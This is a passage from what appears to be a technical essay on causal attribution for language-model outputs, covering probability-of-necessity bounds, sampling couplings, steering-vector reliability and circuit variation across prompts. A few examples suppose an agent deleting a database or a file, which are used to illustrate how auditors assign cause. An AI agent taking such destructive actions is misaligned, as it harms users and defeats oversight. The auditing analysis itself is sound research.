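The first condition is easy to meet for an ablated component, because the researcher can run the same prompts with and without it. The second is also easy to meet if the component is part of every ordinary run. It is harder to meet for a feature that becomes active only on certain prompts, since the feature's activity is evidence about what kind of prompt this was. The third condition seems the hardest. Investigators usually examine an output because something about it was unusual, which is a reason to doubt that it resembles the outputs from a sample of ordinary prompts.

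When the second condition fails, data on people who made their own choices can help. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, give an example in which the drug is dangerous. In a randomised trial, 30% of people die with the drug and 12% without it. Outside the trial, half the population chooses to take it, and 18% of these people die, against 24% of those who decline, which makes the drug look protective. The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 12% of the whole population would die. The people who decline account for all of that 12%, since they are half the population and 24% of them die. None of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, so it caused every death among them. Tian and Pearl's formula for combining the two kinds of data therefore gives a probability of necessity of exactly 1.

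Another way to get a single number is to assume monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention". It means that the factor never prevents an outcome that would otherwise have occurred. In Ann's case, everyone who would recover without aspirin would also recover with it. The entry q − 0.18 is then zero, so the probability of necessity is 0.18 / 0.30, or 0.6. In the ablation examples, assuming monotonicity gives probabilities of necessity of 0.67 and 0.33.

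These are the lowest values in each range because a factor that prevents some outcomes must produce more of the others to reach the same overall rate. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. If it cures one child in three and does nothing for the rest, half the healthy children who took it owe their health to it. If it cures two in three and makes the remaining third ill, all of them owe their health to it.

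Nobody can check monotonicity in patients, because it concerns what would happen to the same person in two incompatible situations. Corradi and Musio (2018), in *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure*, note that even a seemingly safe version of it can fail, for instance in patients allergic to a treatment. If a model always writes the most likely token, a researcher can check monotonicity on her prompts by looking for any where the ablation makes the output appear. Circuits probably don't satisfy monotonicity in general, since edge scores can change sign between prompts.

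### Why excess risk is a different quantity

Epidemiologists have long called the lower bound (p1 − p0) / p1 the excess risk ratio or the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to the second name because the ratio is purely statistical, and it equals the probability of necessity only if there is no confounding and the factor never prevents the outcome. People who use the ratio to attribute a disease to a cause rarely state either assumption.

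The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland raised the further objection that the excess risk ratio counts only the additional cases in an exposed group, and misses those that would have happened anyway but that the exposure brought forward. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005), courts count an exposure as a contributory cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. The share of cases to which the exposure contributed in this sense is called the etiologic fraction. The article describes confusing the excess risk ratio with the probability of causation as a common fallacy.

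Suppose that by age 70, 20 in every 100 unexposed workers and 30 in every 100 exposed workers have developed a disease. The excess is 10 of the 30 cases among exposed workers, or 33%. But if the exposure also gave the other 20 workers their disease ten years early, it contributed to all 30 cases, and the probability that it contributed to any one of them is 100%. The rates at age 70 are the same either way, so telling the two possibilities apart requires knowing how the exposure produces the disease.

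The objection also applies to agents that act over many steps. Suppose an agent deletes a database at step 3 of a run, but at step 30 when a certain component is ablated. The component made no difference to whether the agent deleted the database during the run, but it may have determined whether the agent did so before anyone could intervene. So an investigator has to define the outcome before comparing rates.

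### Information about the case

Data on a characteristic that affects how people respond can narrow the range. Epidemiologists call such a characteristic a covariate. In an example from *The Probability of Causation*, half the population has a characteristic, such as a particular gene. Among people with the gene, 60% recover with aspirin and 12% without it. Among people who lack the gene, aspirin lowers the recovery rate from 24% to 12%.

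Someone who ignored the gene would see overall recovery rates of 36% with aspirin and 18% without, which put the probability of necessity between 0.5 and 1. If Ann turns out to have the gene, the range shrinks to between 0.8 and 1. If she lacks it, the data leave the full range of 0 to 1. Knowing about the gene helps even if nobody tests her. Five sixths of the people who recover with aspirin have the gene, and their probability of necessity is at least 0.8, so Ann's is at least 0.67.

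Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds of this kind from covariates measured in both experimental and observational studies. For a language model, the prompt's format could have the same role as the gene, since the circuits that Franco and colleagues traced for single prompts cluster by format.

The investigator still has to decide which characteristics to match on. With k yes-or-no characteristics, each of the 2^k possible choices defines a different reference class, and Corradi and Musio warn that the choice can change the conclusion significantly. They propose a statistical procedure that searches for the comparison group that best satisfies the fundamental conditions. This is better than choosing a group by intuition, but the procedure can only search among recorded characteristics.

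### Information about the mechanism

A mediator is a variable through which the factor acts on the outcome. Suppose that aspirin can cure a headache only by producing a certain state in the blood. Aspirin raises the chance of that state from 2.5% to 25%. People in that state recover 90% of the time, and everyone else 10%. These figures are consistent with the original trial, in which 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it.

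Knowing this mechanism lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.76, even if nobody measures the state in Ann. Aspirin can affect someone's recovery only if it changes their state. It can switch the state on in at most 25% of people and off in at most 2.5%, so it can affect recovery in at most 27.5%. The people affected are those it cures, a share q, and those whose recovery it prevents, a share q − 0.18. Therefore 2q − 0.18 is at most 0.275, so q is at most 0.2275, and dividing by 0.30 gives the upper bound of 0.76. The lower bound stays at 0.6.

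Measuring whether Ann herself was in the state narrows the range much more. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio proved that when the whole effect passes along a chain, the probability of causation for the chain is the product of the probabilities for its observed links. If Ann was in the state, the probability that aspirin put her there is at least 0.9, and the probability that the state then cured her is at least 0.89. Multiplying these lower bounds gives 0.8, so the probability that aspirin cured her is between 0.8 and 1. If she was not in the state, aspirin could have cured her only by switching the state off, and the probability of that is at most 0.03.

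The formal case for mechanistic evidence is that the same two rates are compatible with a probability above 0.8 and with one below 0.03, and an investigator can use an observation from inside the process to determine which applies. A record of a model's activations during the disputed run could serve the same purpose as Ann's blood test.

The same mathematics limits what such a record can establish. Political scientists distinguish a "hoop test", which a true explanation must pass, from a "smoking gun", which would nearly prove it. Dawid and colleagues found that mediators can provide a hoop test but generally not a smoking gun. An absent link can reduce the probability to zero, but no number of present links can raise the lower bound above 1 − p0. In the children's medicine example, evidence from an endless chain of similar steps raises the lower bound only from 0.5 to 0.58. The best possible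 chain raises it to 0.67, because a third of the children would have been healthy anyway.

This limit is severe for circuits with backups. If "Mary" would still appear 80% of the time with the name movers ablated, then p0 is 0.8, and no activity further along the chain can raise the guaranteed minimum above 0.2.

How much an intermediate step reveals depends on which step is observed. In another of their examples, 121 dominoes stand in a row, and each has a 0.995 chance of falling if the one before it falls and a 0.005 chance if it doesn't. The first and last have fallen, and the probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 0.461. Finding that the second domino fell raises this lower bound only to 0.463, because its fall was already expected. Finding that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501, which would meet the civil court standard of "more likely than not". If either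 were found standing, the lower bound would be zero. The middle domino's advantage depends on the steps being alike, and the layers of a transformer are not alike.

The results also require that the factor acts only through the mediators and that nothing else affects two links at once. A single attention head rarely satisfies this, because the residual stream lets information pass around it. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) shows that when some of the effect bypasses the mediator, the upper bound calculated with the mediator can be higher or lower than the one calculated without it. In one example, using the mediator gives an upper bound of 0.95 and ignoring it gives 0.88, so the analyst should keep the lower figure. Dawid and colleagues conclude that knowing the conditions under which a factor works typically narrows the range more than knowing the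 path by which it works. If that holds for language models, an investigator may learn more by identifying the kind of prompt than by tracing another step of the circuit.

### When the output was a random draw

So far the outcome has been binary, but the next token can take tens of thousands of values. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) covers this case by proving sharp bounds for causes and outcomes with any finite number of values. A more serious complication is that a model usually draws its tokens at random.

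Suppose that for one Mary-and-John sentence, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" a probability of 0.4, and that ablating the name movers reverses these figures. In the disputed run, the model wrote "Mary". An investigator with full access to the model knows both sets of probabilities exactly, but she still can't say whether the model would have written "Mary" with the name movers ablated, because that depends on how the random draw in one run corresponds to the random draw in the other. A rule that connects the two draws is called a coupling.

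Suppose the decoder picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes "Mary" if u is below 0.6. The investigator can keep the same u and rerun the model with the heads ablated. If the decoder now writes "Mary" when u is below 0.4, the output changes only for values between 0.4 and 0.6. These are a third of the values that originally produced "Mary", so the probability of necessity is 0.33. But the decoder could instead write "Mary" in the ablated run when u is 0.6 or more, which also happens 40% of the time. Every value that originally produced "Mary" then produces "John", so the probability of necessity is 1.

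Other couplings give the values in between. If the ablated decoder writes "Mary" when u falls between a and a + 0.4, the probability of necessity rises smoothly from 0.33 to 1 as a increases from 0.2 to 0.6. These two values are the limits that the general formula gives for rates of 0.6 and 0.4. All these couplings produce the same two rates, so no amount of resampling the model can distinguish between the couplings.

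Another option is to draw a fresh random number for the ablated run, which makes the probability of necessity 1 − p0, or 0.6. Dawid and Musio describe both approaches. A structural causal model keeps everything random the same across the actual and imagined worlds, while their stochastic model lets some of it vary independently. They regard the choice of what to hold fixed as "a matter of imagination rather than science" and think it should depend on the problem.

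A real decoder has a definite rule for turning pseudo-random numbers into tokens, so an investigator who has the random seed can replay it with the heads off and get a definite answer. However, that answer may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the tokens in the vocabulary. Oberst and Sontag (2019) give an example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, in numbered order, with lengths equal to the probabilities. A random number that gave the second outcome before the intervention then gives the third after it. If the sampler swaps the last two outcomes in the order, the same number gives the fourth.

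The first of these answers seems wrong. The intervention did not change the probability of the second outcome and made the third less likely, so it is hard to see why the third should replace the second. Oberst and Sontag rule out such results with a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, another outcome can replace the one that occurred only if the intervention multiplied the other outcome's probability by a larger factor. When there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

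They then give a sampling method that satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max method. For each outcome i, the sampler draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise from a Gumbel distribution:

g_i = −log(−log u_i)

The Gumbel-max trick adds independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To find out what would have happened after an intervention, an analyst keeps the noise and replaces the probabilities with those the model gives after the intervention. If nobody recorded the noise, the analyst can draw many sets of it, discard those that would not have produced the observed outcome under the original probabilities, and use the rest.

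When "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, the Gumbel-max method gives a probability of necessity of 0.33, the lowest value in the range, as monotonicity requires. With more tokens, it may not give the lowest value. In the example with four outcomes, the method keeps the second outcome about 77% of the time and replaces it with the fourth about 23% of the time. Another coupling would keep the second outcome every time, since its probability did not change. Stability therefore rules out some strange answers but still allows more than one coupling.

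Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to regenerate text with the same noise, which takes little extra memory because the program can recreate the noise from stored random states. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) is more useful to an investigator because it covers interventions on the model itself, including ablations, and infers the noise behind an existing text. It then generates the text the altered model would have written with that noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the same formula, with logits in place of log probabilities.

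Keeping the noise fixed makes the most sense for the first token that changes. After that, the two texts have different contexts, and the noise that helped select "delete" at the fiftieth position in one text may help select a word in the middle of an unrelated sentence in the other. The probability can still be calculated, but it becomes less clear why the noise at that position should count as the same chance event in both texts.

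### Are these counterfactuals meaningful?

A sceptic can object that no experiment can show a coupling to be wrong. Oberst and Sontag accept that data alone can't distinguish their method from any other that gives the same probabilities. Dawid and Musio go further and warn against assuming that a formula means something just because it is mathematically well formed. On this view, the claim that the model would have written "John" with the same luck describes the analyst's choice of method more than it describes the model.

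One reply is that a convention can be useful without being true. Oberst and Sontag tested their Gumbel-max method on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They had trained a treatment policy on 1,000 records that omitted blood glucose, and standard evaluations wrongly rated it above the simulated doctors' policy. Their method was just as optimistic overall, but it picked out the 10% of records in which a patient had died and would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one of these records, they found that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The false counterfactual had led them to a real fault, which supports using such counterfactuals to choose which cases to examine, but not as findings about those cases.

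Courts also choose an imagined world for comparison as a matter of policy. When American states sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have argued that smokers save the health services money by dying early. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg report that courts have usually refused to hear this defence. The courts instead compare the actual costs with those of a world in which people live as long as they did but in better health. An auditing standard could likewise name a coupling, so that everyone would at least answer the same question.

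The better reply, I think, is to report the range, which needs no coupling at all.

The limits of the range depend only on p1 and p0, which anyone with the model can estimate by running it repeatedly. When p1 is larger than p0, the width of the range is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, divided by p1. The range is therefore narrow if the output was almost certain with the factor present, or if it almost never occurs once the factor is removed. Suppose an agent had a 5% chance of deleting a file. If ablating a component lowers the chance to 4%, the probability of necessity is between 0.2 and 1, and its exact value depends on the choice of coupling. If ablation lowers the chance to 0.1%, the probability of necessity is at least 0.98 under every coupling, so the sceptic's objection no longer matters.

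## Whether all cases of a task share one mechanism

Rates measured across many prompts describe a disputed output only if the component works the same way on the prompt that produced that output as on the others. When a factor's effect differs in strength or direction between cases, statisticians call this effect heterogeneity. Suppose a researcher runs each of 100 prompts many times, with and without a certain attention head. The table shows three invented results, each with the rate of a particular output before and after ablating the head.

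| Pattern | Prompts 1–50 | Prompts 51–100 | All 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 50% |
| Uniform | 100% → 50% | 100% → 50% | 100% → 50% |
| Opposed | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 50% → 50% |

In both the split and uniform patterns, the ablation halves the overall rate, so someone who knew only the overall rates would put the probability of necessity at 0.5. That figure is correct for every prompt in the uniform pattern and for no prompt in the split pattern, where the output depended entirely on the head in 50 prompts and not at all in the other 50.

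In the opposed pattern, the head's average effect is zero, so a researcher who ranked components by average effect would leave it out of the circuit. Yet on the prompts that normally produce the output, the model never produced it without the head.

A researcher can tell the three patterns apart if she compares the results for each prompt as well as the averages.

### Steering vectors, prompt by prompt

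Some of the clearest measurements concern steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, such as towards flattery. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed theirs from multiple-choice questions in which one answer displays a trait and the other doesn't. For each question x in a dataset D, they recorded the activations a at one layer with the trait's answer filled in (y+) and with the other answer filled in (y−). The vector is the average difference:

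v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(x, y+) − a(x, y−)]

They added λv to the activations on new questions, trying seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5. Each time, they recorded the logit of the trait's answer minus the logit of the other answer. If the vector works, this difference rises with λ. They fit a line to the difference as a function of λ and call its slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

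Earlier work had mostly reported average effects. Across 40 datasets, Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes for every trait, including negative ones, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. The slopes tended to cluster around one value when the median slope was high, but more often formed two clusters when it was low, sometimes with one below zero. The two-cluster result is close to the opposed pattern in the table.

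Part of this spread came simply from how the answers were labeled. In one dataset the vector worked better when the answer showing the trait was labeled B, and in another when it was labeled A. The researchers had already balanced the labels when they computed the vectors, so more careful balancing would not have removed this bias. In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained even after they accounted for labels. An auditor who knows that a "flattery" vector works on average therefore can't assume that it acts through flattery on a given question.

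Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied what makes a vector reliable, using 36 datasets and Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering worked more consistently when the individual differences in the sum above pointed in similar directions. This makes sense because an average of differences that point in many directions may represent few of them. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun computed vectors for the same trait from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well.

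The problem persists in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), which reports that steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A multiplier of 8 shifted the output for almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. Steering that strong probably reveals little about how the model ordinarily produces its answer.

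One apparent exception comes from a study of how models read words such as "some", which people often take to mean "some but not all". In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), steering with a vector of fixed strength made this stronger reading more common in all four models tested. The ranking of the items before steering had almost no relation to their ranking afterwards, which the paper interprets as a relatively homogeneous increase. That interpretation is doubtful because adding the same amount to every item would have kept them in order. The items must have shifted by different amounts, even if nearly all moved in the same direction.

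Differences between prompts are at least partly predictable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a classifier on the model's internal states, with and without steering, during the first few tokens of a response. The classifier predicts whether steering will succeed, though it mistakes 20% to 37% of the successes for cases in which the steering was too weak. All these experiments add something to the model that may never arise in an ordinary run, so they are only indirect evidence about its own mechanisms. But they show that the same intervention at the same layer can have opposite effects on prompts that a reader would put in the same category.

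### Parts that recur from prompt to prompt

To check whether a model's mechanisms vary between prompts, researchers can find a circuit for each prompt separately and count how many parts recur. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the Mary-and-John sentences. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and 1,000 prompts per task.

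For each prompt, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, C_i. The task circuit, S, consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task circuit:

reuse_i = |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Median reuse of whole attention heads and MLP blocks was 88.6% with an attribution method called EAP-IG and 78.4% with another called RelP. Both methods estimate the effect of patching without patching each part in turn. For neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks, median reuse was only 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. Requiring a part to appear in every prompt's circuit lowered average reuse of heads and MLP blocks to 38.5% with EAP-IG. Almost no neurons appeared in even 85% of the circuits.

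Judging by the figures for whole components, a component from the task circuit will usually have mattered on the disputed prompt too, but the same components matter for almost everything else the model does. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuit of another task. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Such a block may have been necessary for a particular output, but it would also be necessary for most others, so identifying it does little to explain that output.

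Addition was an exception. Ablating the components that were in the circuit for addition but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits were much more specific. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered performance by about 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit with EAP-IG, and 27 points more with RelP. The few neurons that recur therefore seem important, but they are only a small part of what the method selects on a typical prompt. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so features did not clearly combine the advantages of both levels.

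Low reuse doesn't prove that each prompt has its own mechanism. A neuron that appears in 49% of the circuits counts as not reused at all, and two neurons might do the same job on different prompts. The choice of parts also depends heavily on the attribution method. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. For whole components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

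### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested whether a single circuit that works well on a whole dataset shows that the prompts share a mechanism. They mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of the two datasets. This circuit was no larger than the others, at 5% of the model's edges, and scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

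The mixed circuit was largely two circuits combined, rather than a common method for the two tasks. Of its edges, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the one for entity binding, 15% only in the one for addition, and 2% in neither. A researcher who had started with the mixture and looked only at the score would have had no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two others.

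The same could happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. The Mary-and-John sentences, for instance, had versions with two or three people. For each pair of variants, they took the circuit found on one and ran it on the other. They counted a failure only if the transferred circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain. The table shows the number of pairs with each result across three models.

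| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The seven that transferred in neither are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 that transferred in one direction are harder to interpret, because the circuit that transfers may include everything the other variant needs, or the two mechanisms may share some parts.

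Small changes to a question could greatly reduce a circuit's faithfulness. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question and only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. A user would consider these the same request. An investigator who used the first-item circuit to explain a wrong answer about the eighth item would probably be relying on the wrong mechanism.

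### Circuits that change with the sentence

Two further studies suggest that the form of a sentence matters. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined subject–verb agreement, in which a model must continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 examples written in different templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for the words).

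The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group were similar, but they shared almost no edges with circuits from the other group. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and in both models on two other tasks, including the Mary-and-John sentences. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one example to encourage a plural verb in another, but the model became more likely to produce a singular verb. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since there is no limit to the ways it can be phrased.

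Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt from a single run, varying both the order of the names and the surrounding wording in the Mary-and-John sentences. They found that which of these differences matters depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for sentences that introduce the recipient first, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", and one for sentences that introduce the giver first. The rest of the wording had little influence. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters based on the wording.

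They also compared what passed between the components. Head 9.9, one of the name movers, copies the recipient's name whichever name comes first, but it is guided by different information in each case. When the recipient comes second, several earlier heads tag the name as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses the tag to find it. That tag would pick out the wrong person when the recipient comes first, and the head instead depends on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the signals clearly differed.

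This helps reconcile the high reuse of components that Li and Subramani measured with the differences between prompts that other researchers found. The same heads can appear in every circuit while the computation passing through them changes. Franco and colleagues saw the same pattern when they translated the sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The components were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. An investigator who found that a name mover was active would therefore still not know why it selected that name.

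A circuit's faithfulness on a single disputed prompt can be misleading as a test of whether the circuit covers that prompt. Wu and colleagues explain that faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it becomes unstable when the full model's effect is small. Suppose that changing "book" to "books" shifts the full model's preference between verbs by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.3. The faithfulness is 3, far from the 1 that would indicate a perfect match, although the shifts differ by only 0.2. If the full model's shift on another prompt is 5 and the circuit's is 4, the faithfulness is 0.8, much closer to 1, although the difference is five times as large.

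In one real example, a circuit with 31 edges missed the ideal score of 1 by 0.27, and a larger circuit for the same sentence missed it by about 80. Wu and colleagues consider such extreme scores mostly harmless. This is a fair defence of the circuit, but it doesn't always hold for the output. If the model was nearly undecided between two verbs, even a small difference could change which one it wrote, so an investigator should report the raw difference along with the ratio.

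### Different circuits for one mechanism

All these studies found circuits that differ between prompts, but that may not mean the mechanisms differ too. The best reason for doubt comes from Makou and colleagues, who gave five Pythia models a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target.

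They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurred in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they searched for a circuit on three separate samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one if the model's output barely changes without it.

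The circuits looked different, but most of the difference arose even when the task and the words' frequency stayed the same. Two searches on words from the same frequency band produced circuits with an average overlap of between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the model. For words from different bands, the overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. A model often has several routes that can each do part of the task, and a method that removes edges one by one has to keep some and discard others. A slight difference in the sample can change which ones it keeps.

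To find out whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers began with the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found only for one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. The ratio of these gains is the transfer efficiency:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

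Edges that did a job needed only for rare words should raise accuracy much less on other bands than on their own. In the largest model, adding a band's own edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01. Across the five models, the ratio was between 0.81 and 0.97.

Makou and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use any of the circuits. They replaced the activity at the last position of one prompt with the activity from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

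A test that could not detect a difference in mechanism would have given the same result, so the researchers checked theirs on small transformers trained on a task with two known rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The transfer test clearly separated the rules. Circuits for one rule worked almost perfectly on new samples of that rule, but adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06.

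Comparing lists of edges therefore can't establish that two mechanisms differ. Running each circuit on the other group's prompts gives much better evidence, especially if both circuits fail. Success is more ambiguous, because a circuit can work on another group's prompts by containing that group's mechanism as well as its own, as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding did. Measuring the gain from the edges that differ, as Makou and colleagues did, helps rule this out.

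By this standard, Rai and colleagues have the strongest evidence for different mechanisms, because they tested transfer. The overlap between their circuits would have been a poor guide to transfer, since the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on differences in structure, as do Franco and colleagues. Still, an overlap near zero between sentence templates is much more striking than the overlaps in the copying task, and noise from the search would not easily explain a head that receives opposite signals.

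The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Copying is the only task on which both sets of transfer tests can be compared, and all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred in both directions. Makou and colleagues also repeated their experiment on subject–verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues had found almost separate circuits. They kept the template fixed and changed only how common the nouns were, and the transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. Replacing the words in a fixed sentence often seems to leave the mechanism unchanged, whereas changing the sentence's structure may change it. This is only a rough guide, because in the boxes example, asking about the eighth item instead of the first changes the mechanism but hardly changes the sentence.

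Interchangeable circuits can also disagree about individual outputs. In the four larger Pythia models, two circuits agreed on whether a given prompt would get the right answer in 78% to 93% of cases. Circuits found on different frequency bands agreed slightly more often than circuits found on the same band, which supports the view that the models don't use different mechanisms for words of different frequency. But an investigator who used one circuit to explain a particular answer could have reached a different conclusion if she had found the circuit on a different sample of prompts.

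### Choosing a reference class

If mechanisms can differ within a task, an investigator has to decide which prompts to compare the disputed one with. The group whose statistics she applies is its reference class. The reference class problem is that any prompt belongs to many groups, which may have different statistics, and the statistics alone don't determine which group to use.

The firm's record in which GPT-2 small wrote "John" instead of "Mary" fits several classes of sentence. It is about two people, mentions Mary twice, and introduces one of them before the other. It may also be in the passive voice or contain an unusual surname. The results of Franco and colleagues suggest that sentences should be grouped first by the order of the names for GPT-2 small, while wording would matter more for Pythia-160M. The appropriate class therefore depends on the model, and a reader's sense of which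 sentences are alike may not help.

Narrower classes usually fit the case better but contain fewer prompts. Suppose the investigator wants to know how often the error survives an ablation, and the true rate is 50%. A sample of 1,000 prompts gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If only 20 of those prompts match the record in name order, voice and number of mentions, the margin for that group is about 22 points. The narrowest class contains only the record itself, so it fits perfectly but provides no statistics about other prompts.

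Unlike someone studying a disease, she can produce more cases by writing new prompts for the language model. This removes most of the sampling error, but the new prompts match the record only in the respects she thought to preserve. If the model's mechanism changed because of the surname, testing a thousand sentences with the right name order doesn't help.

Prompts can also be grouped by the model's activity. Rai and colleagues propose grouping them by attribution pattern. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the strongest edges that together account for 99% of the total. They compress this pattern into 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns. They then search for a separate circuit in each group.

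This worked well when the differences were large. In GPT-2 small, the procedure sorted a mix of Mary-and-John sentences and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. It also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All the Mary-and-John examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

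The resulting circuits were less impressive. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two pairs. When circuits had transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The algorithm's own estimate of the number of variants within a task also produced too many groups, so the researchers gave it the correct number, which nobody would know for a collection of real transcripts.

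An investigator could compute the attribution pattern of the disputed prompt and look for the nearest group, but Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new examples. There will always be a nearest group, even if the prompt uses a mechanism found in none of them, so she would need a rule for deciding when a prompt is too far from all the groups. The pattern would also depend on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP scores for the components on the same prompt and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

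Tan and colleagues computed steering vectors with ordinary prompts, then applied them after changing the system prompt or the user's instructions. Vectors that had worked before usually still worked, though less well on average, and they carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. Similar behaviour is therefore some reason to put two prompts in the same class, but it can't be decisive, since two mechanisms can produce the same answer.

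Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of examples that engage the same circuit. That would make the reference class correct by definition, but they acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to determine which templates share a circuit. Until someone does, an investigator can at least repeat the analysis with several plausible classes. If the head appears necessary in all of them, the choice of class matters less. If it appears necessary in only some, she should report the disagreement instead of choosing the class that gives the clearest result.

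### From template sentences to agent transcripts

Almost all the circuit evidence comes from short prompts with a known right answer. The copying prompts of Makou and colleagues are 21 tokens long, with each part in a fixed position, yet finding the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours. When the researchers put two worked examples before each prompt, accuracy rose and the gap between the bands narrowed in the three largest models. They did not search for circuits on these longer prompts, which would have roughly doubled the computing time. Two added examples were enough to change the models' behaviour, and an agent's transcript can contain thousands of tokens of instructions, files and error messages.

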